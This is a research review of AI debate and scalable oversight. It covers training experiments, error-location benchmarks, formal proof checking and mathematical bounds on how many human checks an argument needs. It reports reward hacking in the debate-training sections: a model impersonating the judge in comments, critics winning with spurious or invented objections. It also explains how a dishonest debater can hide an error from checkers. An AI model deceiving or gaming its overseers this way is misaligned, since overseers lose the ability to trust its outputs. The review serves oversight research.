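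Instead of training a model, researchers can generate several outputs and keep the one that scores best, which takes less compute. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, applied this method to code, logic puzzles and formal mathematics, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters. Choosing the best of ten outputs raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent. In some settings, selection began to favour answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, and more rounds of debate reduced this. Improving the critic along with the solver had no measurable benefit over keeping the critic fixed. They again measured accuracy and resistance to this kind of exploitation.

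*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes the fullest training experiment, run at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and receives a reward if the judge accepts it. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which earns whatever reward the solver loses.

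Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time, and its reward rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and training without a critic. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

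The benefit depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections, and the longest limit tested was 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the default outcome of debate training. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

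Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. Like the DeepMind experiment, this work measured whether answers and verdicts were correct.

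A smaller finding by Kenton and colleagues bears more directly on checking an argument step by step. They asked the solver, without a critic, to set out its solution in numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, possibly because following the format took effort that the model needed for the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic on solutions whose correctness they knew. It learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the true verdict. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of an honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false but cannot show why. However, the critic may well have found the error and failed to communicate it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that progress was slow because the judge was hard to persuade or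 the feedback was noisy, and they did not measure whether the critic could identify the faulty step. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, so exposing a bad step did not by itself settle the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to cope with obfuscation. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses which subclaim the debate examines next. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play these roles on QuALITY questions. They started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and worked up to an eight-billion-parameter model, which took four days to train for 120 rounds.

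In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put almost everything near 50 per cent. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to models trained in this way, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. Their evidence is too weak to support that denial, because small models that cannot split a claim coherently would fail under almost any rules.

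Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and they kept their argument trees shallow to save computation. They plan to run a test with deep trees, hidden errors and checks that take unequal effort, but only in the last stage of their future work. No published experiment with language models appears to have included such a test yet.

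## How well people and AI models locate errors in long reasoning

There is more evidence on how well people and models find errors in long reasoning when nobody is trying to hide the errors. Most of it comes from mathematics, where specialists can usually agree eventually on whether a step is wrong.

An error may stay hidden because nobody has looked in the right place yet, or because nobody involved could find it with the time and methods they have, as with an obfuscated argument. Nearly all the evidence from mathematics concerns errors that somebody eventually found, because people can only record the errors they find.

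### Two long proofs

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

The hard case is an uncoloured region whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Suppose the neighbours, in order, are blue, red, yellow, green and red. Kempe wanted to recolour both red neighbours so that the region in the middle could be red. He turned one of them green by swapping red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green regions that contained it. He then turned the other yellow by swapping red and yellow in the same way. Either swap works by itself, but on some maps doing both leaves two adjacent regions red.

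Percy Heawood produced such a map in 1890, and in 1896 Charles de la Vallée-Poussin made the same point with a map of only 15 regions. Anyone with coloured pencils can follow the swaps on a map that small, so mathematicians could have found Kempe's error sooner. Perhaps few looked for it. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

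Kempe's critics in the 1880s also had no separate reason to think that his proof must contain a mistake, whereas the honest debater in an obfuscated debate knows that the conclusion is false. Kempe's conclusion, the four-colour theorem, is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, was hard to check for a different reason. It combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculation. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74.05 per cent of space. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but they could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a team that rewrote the entire proof so that a computer could check every step, finishing in 2014.

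The proof was sound, but the referees could not tell whether it had no fatal error or they had missed one. An obfuscated argument would have left them with the same uncertainty. They lacked the capacity to check so many steps, but a computer could check them.

### Asking a model for the first wrong step

Several research groups have measured how well language models find errors by giving them a solution in numbered steps and asking for the first wrong one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. In one solution, the model has to find an angle between 0 and 180 degrees with the same cosine as 568 degrees. It correctly reduces 568 to 208, then uses the false rule that an angle and 180 degrees minus that angle have the same cosine, and gets 28 degrees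 instead of 152.

The test requires finding only the first error because it is often unclear how to judge the steps after it. If a solution gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the later steps may be correct algebra using the wrong number.

People with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled the solutions. They hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to compare. Up to five annotators labelled each solution, and the researchers discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30 per cent of the total. The first three annotators had agreed on less than half of the remaining flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

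ProcessBench therefore tests errors that several experts could locate when given a correct solution. If none of them could find the error in a solution, they would have labelled that solution as correct, and if they could not agree on the error, the solution would probably have been removed from the test.

The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Zheng and colleagues also found that a correct final answer did not reliably indicate correct reasoning. In the hardest group, 51.8 per cent of the solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step.

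Scores fell sharply when the test used better models' work on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads. Most of the problems had no short answer to check a solution against. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps, and reviewers checked their work three times. The annotators counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier mistake, and they found 780 such steps.

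More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. An Olympiad proof generally depends on every step being correct, so a few wrong steps are enough to invalidate most proofs.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as checkers. The scores below again balance accuracy on correct and flawed work.

| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first wrong step |
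|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The last model in the table is a process reward model, which its developers trained specifically to score reasoning steps. It scored 78.3 for identifying the first wrong step on ProcessBench, about twice its score here. The weaker checkers did badly mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

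GPT-5 was much better at telling whether a solution was flawed than at naming the first flaw. These scores don't establish that it was in the honest debater's predicament. A checker got credit for judging a flawed solution correctly if it called any step wrong, even a step that was fine. A checker that didn't name the first error may also have found a real one later in the solution. Human annotators had already located an error in every flawed solution.

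*FaithSieve* (2026) scores systems both on detecting errors and on locating them. Binary accuracy measures how often a system correctly calls a proof valid or invalid, and exact accuracy also requires it to name the first wrong step. For supervision, exact accuracy matters more when the judge needs to see the flaw. Binary accuracy is enough only if the judge already trusts the checker.

The Hard2Verify scores are a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than GPT-5. Results from 2026 still show weaknesses in some kinds of checker. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used ProcessBench to test a new way of training models to score reasoning steps. The resulting model did 9.2 per cent better than a process reward model trained in the same setup, but the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on far more labelled steps, still had the best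 overall score. A model trained on guessed labels did very badly. Checkers of this type seem to need training data in which somebody has already located many errors.

General-purpose models do well on familiar mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a plain check of each whole proof on 21 difficult proofs, ten of which were invalid. The checker found the errors in eight of the ten. It had trouble with proofs that presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. Because only ten proofs were flawed, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Still, the failures give reason to expect a checker to do worse on new mathematics, where a supervisor would need it most.

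Experts also miss errors in material they have prepared carefully. FrontierMath is a set of 350 very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set, and published the corrected version in June. The errors had gone unnoticed since the problems were written, but reviewers could find them when they looked again.

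To test checkers on errors that nobody else can find, somebody would have to plant the errors and record where they are. For instance, a person who multiplies two large primes knows the factors even if nobody else can recover them, and could use them to label the false step in an argument that no such factors exist. Some benchmarks already contain planted errors, but their designers did not try to make them impossible for every checker to find. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because these may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. That is a good reason in a test of ordinary checking, but it means their test does not cover errors that no checker can find.

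### Linking each step to its premises

If the fortieth step of a solution depends only on the third and the seventeenth, a checker that knows this can read three steps instead of forty. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a model to identify which earlier statements each step relies on, and reports that these links help models find errors.

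The links also make it easier to identify where an error began. If a solution gets x wrong and then reasons correctly from that value, a checker can mark the later step as valid given its premises and trace the error to the earlier one.

The method works only if each step is linked to the right premises. On one set of correct solutions, GPT-4o found 92.6 per cent of the premises that the steps used, but only 73.9 per cent of the premises it listed were correct. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found 80.1 per cent, and 56.0 per cent of the premises it listed were correct. An extra premise mostly gives the checker more to read, but a missing one can make a sound step look unjustified. On solutions with errors, where a checker needs the links most, only 67.0 per cent of the premises GPT-4o listed were correct.

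Premise links should help most when a reader misses an error because the relevant steps are far apart. They help much less with an obfuscated argument like the one about RSA-2048, where the connections between the claims are already explicit and the hard part is telling which claim is false.

### What a proof checker changes

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The program checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and results already proved. It rejects a proof with even one false step, whether the proof has 1,024 steps or a million.

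A proof checker also doesn't accept a step just because it seems plausible. In Lean, the dishonest debater in the factoring debate would have to prove every claim it makes, and it can't, because at least one is false. As long as the axioms are consistent and the checker works properly, nobody can get a false formal statement accepted by hiding a flaw in a long proof.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a person wants to know whether any positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Mathematicians proved long ago that none do. But if the formal statement mistakenly allows zero, an AI system can prove that a solution exists with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every step is correct, and the person still gets the wrong answer to their question.

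An error in the statement is usually easier to find than one in the proof, because the statement is much shorter. But the reader must also check the definitions the statement uses, and in advanced mathematics there may be many. A leader considering a strategy recommended by an AI system cannot get the same protection, because the strategy depends on forecasts and judgements that cannot be proved from axioms.

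Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a valid Lean proof may not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof even though the written one was wrong.

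Bastounis and colleagues explain why an AI system that has to produce a valid Lean proof can easily depart from the argument it was given. The system keeps revising its attempt until it passes Lean's check, and the final version need not follow the original argument. If the original is wrong, only a different proof can pass.

They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of a much more important proof, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. It concerns a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. At one point, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so establishes a weaker bound. At another, the two use different methods and reach different bounds.

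Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes. This is encouraging for debates in which the opponent can point to the suspect step, but it is much weaker evidence about a checker that has to search the whole paper. Bastounis and colleagues say that confirming such mismatches by hand takes a lot of careful work.

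They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve even that task in every case. Their theorem concerns the hardest possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a translation into Lean will go wrong in practice.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model, which greatly increased the amount of AI reasoning that needs checking. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that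 the results without formal proofs could contain mistakes.

Less than a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

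Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a *Scientific American* report that experts found the sign error. Somebody found the sign error very quickly, so it was not the kind of error an obfuscated argument requires.

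At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawn manuscripts. It also cited an account in *The Conversation* that OpenAI had corrected others whose errors invalidated their conclusions. The three withdrawals and 14 early revisions together affect about 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts. We can't use this figure to estimate how many manuscripts are wrong, because it includes only problems that people found and OpenAI acted on, and some of the revisions may have been minor.

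About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. For these, readers can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the intended one, though they can't assume the manuscript gives the same proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is more worried about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

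Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. It would be especially useful to know how often the model produced a convincing but false proof that OpenAI caught before publication. If this happened often, readers would have more reason to suspect that OpenAI missed others.

Many errors may go unnoticed because the manuscripts are so unpleasant to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If the specialists best placed to find an error give up on the text, the lack of reported errors is hardly evidence that the proof is sound.

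On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, so most mathematicians have not had the chance to examine it. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before anyone publishes it. Like Hales's referees, they may find no error and still be unable to certify every step.

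## How many checks an argument needs

A proof checker can check every step of a formal proof, but a person supervising an AI system has time to check only a few steps of an argument in ordinary language. After their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano concluded that checking a few steps is enough only for some arguments. If the judge can't count on debaters to find flaws, the judge can trust an argument only when a random walk down its tree of steps would find a flaw if there were one. A random walk is enough if the argument is small, or if it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong.

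Suppose k of an argument's n leaves are false. A leaf picked at random is false with probability k/n, so it takes about 3n/k picks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. When a tenth of the leaves are false, about 30 picks are enough, however large the argument is. If one false leaf among a million ruins the argument, the judge needs about three million picks, or 950,000 if it never picks the same leaf twice.

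No person will check 950,000 leaves, though a model trained to imitate human rulings might. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a model can check that many, a complicated debate isn't needed, because both debaters can write out their entire arguments and the model can check every step. Debate may still let people verify arguments too large to check unaided, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

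### From PSPACE to MA

They also express this limit in complexity theory as the drop from PSPACE to MA. Cross-examination had extended the 2018 result to NEXP, the class of questions for which a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. But both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

A debater that runs in polynomial time often can't tell which branch is false, and it can't write out an exponentially long argument. It can at most write an argument of polynomial length for the judge to check, as in the complexity class MA. MA is named for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.

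A reader suggested that both debaters first write out detailed arguments and then quote from each other's text. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she would run a debate in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the written argument, so efficient debaters still get no further than MA. Barnes and Christiano offered this as an analogy and did not prove a theorem about AI systems.

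A judge can quickly confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, so the difficulty is in finding it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a computation consists of about a million elementary operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge can then settle the debate by reading 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation, and three for its claimed result and two inputs. In general, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, even for the hardest questions that debate can decide.

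### Two claims about the literature

Li and colleagues quantify how robust an argument is. In their example about published papers, people accept a statistical assumption if a majority of 99 papers are correct and support it. A debater splits the claim into 99 subclaims, one for each paper, and states which are true.

If the debater says that 66 papers support the assumption, 50 would still be a majority, so the claim is false only if at least 17 of these subclaims are false. If the claim is false, an opponent who checks one subclaim at random catches a lie at least 17 times in 66. With eleven random checks, the opponent catches one about 96 per cent of the time.

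If the debater says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false subclaim is enough to overturn the claim. The opponent has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. An opponent that checks 25 has an even chance of missing the false one.

Sensitivity (ρ) is one divided by the catch rate the opponent can guarantee with a single well-chosen random check. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case, which Li and colleagues round to 4, and 50 in the second. When every subclaim has to hold, sensitivity equals the number of subclaims, so a recommendation that needs all of its 60 premises has a sensitivity of 60.

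The opponent only has to understand how the subclaims combine and doesn't need to know which papers are bad. In the original debate proposal, it had to identify the false subclaim itself. The catch rate also doesn't depend on errors being independent. Even if all 17 false subclaims concern papers from one laboratory, a random check is just as likely to find one.

However, the debaters and the judge must agree in advance that a majority of papers settles the question. If journals tend to publish results that favour the assumption, most papers may support it even though it is false, and checking the papers one by one would not reveal this.

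### The formal definition

Let f be any rule that combines the truth values of q subclaims and returns 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let z be the list of truth values the debater stated. A block B is any non-empty set of subclaims, and z^B is z with the values in B reversed. A block is sensitive if f(z^B) differs from f(z), which means that the claim's truth value would change if the debater were wrong about exactly those subclaims.

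The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the largest possible value of

Σ w_B, summed over all sensitive blocks B,

where each weight w_B is at least 0 and, for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem in which each subclaim has room for one unit of weight and the aim is to fit in as much block weight as possible. In the example with 66 supporting papers, we can give every block of 17 papers the same weight and raise it until each paper is full. Each unit of block weight takes up 17 of the 66 units of room, so the total is 66/17.

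The dual problem gives the same number and also shows the opponent where to look. It assigns a weight t_i to each subclaim and asks for the smallest possible value of

Σ t_i, summed over all subclaims i,

where each t_i is at least 0 and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. The total is again 66/17. By a standard theorem about such problems, the two answers always agree.

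The opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight ρ. If the claim is false, the subclaims that the debater got wrong form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. The opponent therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Equal weights work for the papers because they all count the same. Suppose the claim also needs the premise that the papers measured the right quantity. This premise gets a weight of 1 and each supporting paper still gets 1/17, so ρ rises only to 83/17, or about 4.9. The opponent should check the premise about a fifth of the time. If it picked evenly among the premise and the 66 papers, it would check the premise only once in 67 tries.

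The dual predates its use in debate. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) discusses a version that Scott Aaronson introduced. A checker compares the string of bits it receives with the string it expects, at a few random positions. If the function under study gives different answers on the two strings, the checker must find a difference at least half the time. ρ is the number of positions it has to check, up to a constant factor.

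Sensitivity also measures how thinly a dishonest debater can spread its errors. A debater that picks a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights in the best packing, always overturns the claim, yet each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. The logic example with 1,024 leaves has a sensitivity of 1,024, which is why its single error was so hard to find. When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, a debater that always overturns it must give at least one of the 66 subclaims more than a one in four chance of being false.

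Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already defined an equivalent property, called stability, in their work on prover-estimator debate. An earlier version of their paper used conditional probabilities in the definition, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. The two probabilities can differ greatly, as they do for the last leaf in the logic example, which is certainly false if all the others are true.

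### The cost of several levels

Now suppose the debaters split a claim about a paper into 99 subclaims, then split each of those into 99 more, and so on for four levels. The tree has 99^4 leaves, or about 96 million. If the top claim is false and ρ is 4 at every node, the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim each time it picks from under a false claim. After four picks, it therefore reaches a false leaf in at least one run in 4^4, or 256.

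The opponent can repeat the debate with fresh random choices. After 766 runs, it has a 95 per cent chance of having reached at least one false leaf. The judge rules on one leaf per run, so this takes 766 rulings on a tree with 96 million leaves.

The table shows how much the number of runs needed depends on the margin. Each row describes a tree with four levels and 99 subclaims per node, in which the debater claims the same number of true subclaims at every node and lies about as few as possible. The figures use exact values of ρ, so the row for 66 papers shows slightly fewer runs than rounding ρ to 4 would give.

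| Rule | Subclaims stated to be true | Fewest errors that overturn the claim | ρ | Chance of reaching a false leaf per run | Runs for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 1 in 15 | 45 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 227 | 680 |
| Majority | 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 1 in 885 | 2,650 |
| Majority | 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 1 in 7,061 | 21,000 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 6.25 million | 19 million |
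| All must hold | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 in 96 million | 288 million |

An argument needs about 30 times as many checks if the debater claims 55 supporting papers instead of 66. In the last two rows, random checking is no longer feasible for a person.

Adding levels also greatly increases the number of runs. With ρ at 4, a tree of ten levels needs about 3.1 million. Li and colleagues mostly have in mind trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length n. If the depth is log₂ n, for example, 4 to the power of the depth is n², which is manageable in theory but may still be far more than a person can check.

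### Why a cleverer checker cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing leaves can do much better. They combine the judge and an honest opponent into a single checker, and they let it see the whole tree, question the other debater freely and choose each leaf in the light of earlier answers. The only limit is that it can ask for at most m human judgements. If every node has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the tree has d levels, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs

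m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

judgements. The proof starts from one set of answers at the leaves and constructs another that reverses the conclusion but looks almost the same to the checker:

1. Start with answers that make the claim true, and work out how likely the checker is to look at each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most m, because the checker looks at no more than m leaves.
2. Let R be the sensitivity of the tree as a whole, treated as one rule that goes straight from the leaves to the conclusion. Pick a sensitive block of leaves at random, in proportion to the weights in the best packing. Each leaf is in the block with probability at most 1/R, so the checker's probabilities for the leaves in the block add up to at most m/R on average. At least one block has a total no higher than this average.
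3. Reverse the answers in that block. The claim is now false, but the checker notices nothing unless it looks at a leaf in the block, which happens with probability at most m/R. The dishonest debater can say exactly what an honest one would have said if the claim were true.
4. R is at least ρ^d. At the top of the tree, some set of subclaims overturns the claim but receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Below each of these subclaims, some set of smaller ones overturns it and receives at most 1/ρ of the attention given to that branch. After d levels, the share is at most 1/ρ^d.

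A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε accepts the true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε. These two probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε. By the third step, they differ by at most m/R, which is at most m/ρ^d, so m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For the tree with ρ at 4 and four levels, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 231 judgements. The simple method of repeated random runs needs 766, so no checker could save more than about two thirds of the work. For an argument that fails if any one of 1,024 leaves is false, the checker needs at least 922 judgements, which is close to reading every leaf. Li and colleagues note that Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's theory already implied the same ρ^d scaling for trees whose leaves are all separate questions.

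The bound counts every judgement the opponent looks up, as well as those the human judge makes. Other debate rules can leave the human only one leaf to judge, but the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole tree. If an AI system could predict a person's rulings accurately and with little computation, most of the work would take computing time rather than human time. The person would then depend on the predictions being right, including at the few leaves where the error might be.

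### Which assumptions matter

The proof treats human judgement as a black box: a checker can get answers from it but can't see how they are produced. The third step reverses the answers in one block and leaves all the others unchanged. Real judgements are more connected than that. Someone who rejects one paper because of a faulty instrument will probably reject other papers that used it, so a checker could learn about many leaves from one answer.

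*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much a strong connection could help. It studies oracles, or sources of answers, that follow a low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so a false description of the line is wrong almost everywhere, and one random check nearly always exposes it. The verifier needs only one query in the paper's protocol for such oracles, provided that a cheating AI system has limited computing power.

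Nobody has shown that human judgement has this kind of structure. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Li and colleagues say the strongest known methods would require something like reading the code behind human judgement, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption to a lesser degree could help.

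The leaves of the RSA-2048 argument are divisions and involve no black box. A primality test can therefore refute the argument's conclusion without checking any leaf, even though its sensitivity is extremely high. The bound applies when the checker's only evidence about the conclusion comes from the answers at the leaves. It is also specific to one tree, and another argument for the same claim may have a lower sensitivity.

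Li and colleagues also assume that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 leaves were the same question, a single answer would settle them all. In practice, many papers may rely on the same dataset, so one check can cover several subclaims. Suppose 33 of the 66 supporting papers depend entirely on one dataset and the other 33 on another. The claim then fails if either dataset is bad, and the sensitivity falls from 3.9 to 2.

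Assuming that no question repeats can make the checker's task look harder than it is, because repeated questions can only lower the sensitivity. The first three steps of the proof still hold for trees with repeated questions, with R calculated from the distinct questions. Only the fourth step needs the leaves to be different. But papers that share a dataset are weaker evidence than papers with separate data, and a simple majority rule doesn't allow for this.

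The model also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gets one leaf in 100 wrong at random. In 766 runs of the four-level debate, an honest debater would lose about eight times because of the judge's mistakes. A dishonest one might lose only about eleven times, so a single loss no longer proves dishonesty. The judge would have to compare the debater's loss rate with the expected rate of mistakes, and would need about 8,600 runs to be right 95 per cent of the time.

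Asking several people about each leaf would help, unless they all find the same false statement convincing. If three people each make independent mistakes 1 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and an honest debater would usually win all 766 runs.

### One AI system without an opponent

The same difficulty arises when a single AI system tries to convince a verifier without an opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no efficient general method can verify claims about a computation that relies on a black box. In the random oracle model (ROM), the black box gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated. A succinct argument takes much less work to check than the computation took to run. A relativized argument can handle computations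 that include questions to the black box.

Chen and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof by considering a computation that queries the black box many times and whose result depends on every answer being right. Because the answers are random, the verifier cannot infer any of them from the others, so it has to check them all and saves no work. Barbara and colleagues proved that this remains true if the verifier can question the AI system at length, and even if it only has to guard against cheaters with limited computing power.

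Their theorem shows that some computations have no short check, so no method can provide one for every computation. The bound by Li and colleagues gives a number for each individual argument tree, and it holds even when an honest opponent helps the judge. In both proofs, checking is hard because a small error can overturn the conclusion and the answers give no information about one another.

Computations that tolerate errors can still be checked efficiently. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the black box's answers change. Their verifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε against cheaters with limited computing power, however long the computation is. This condition is stricter than low sensitivity because it treats all answers alike. The example with 66 supporting papers and one essential premise has a sensitivity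 of only 4.9, but it isn't robust, since changing that one premise overturns the result.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but a conjunctive argument, which needs every step to be true, still fails if one step is false. If three people judge each of 1,024 leaves, changing two of the 3,072 answers, both about the same leaf, is enough to overturn the conclusion.

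*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way around the impossibility result. Whoever supplies an answer signs it with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. For example, a laboratory could sign the result of each test on a possible drug. The AI system can then prove that it holds signed answers that lead to its conclusion, and the verifier can check the proof quickly without asking the questions again.

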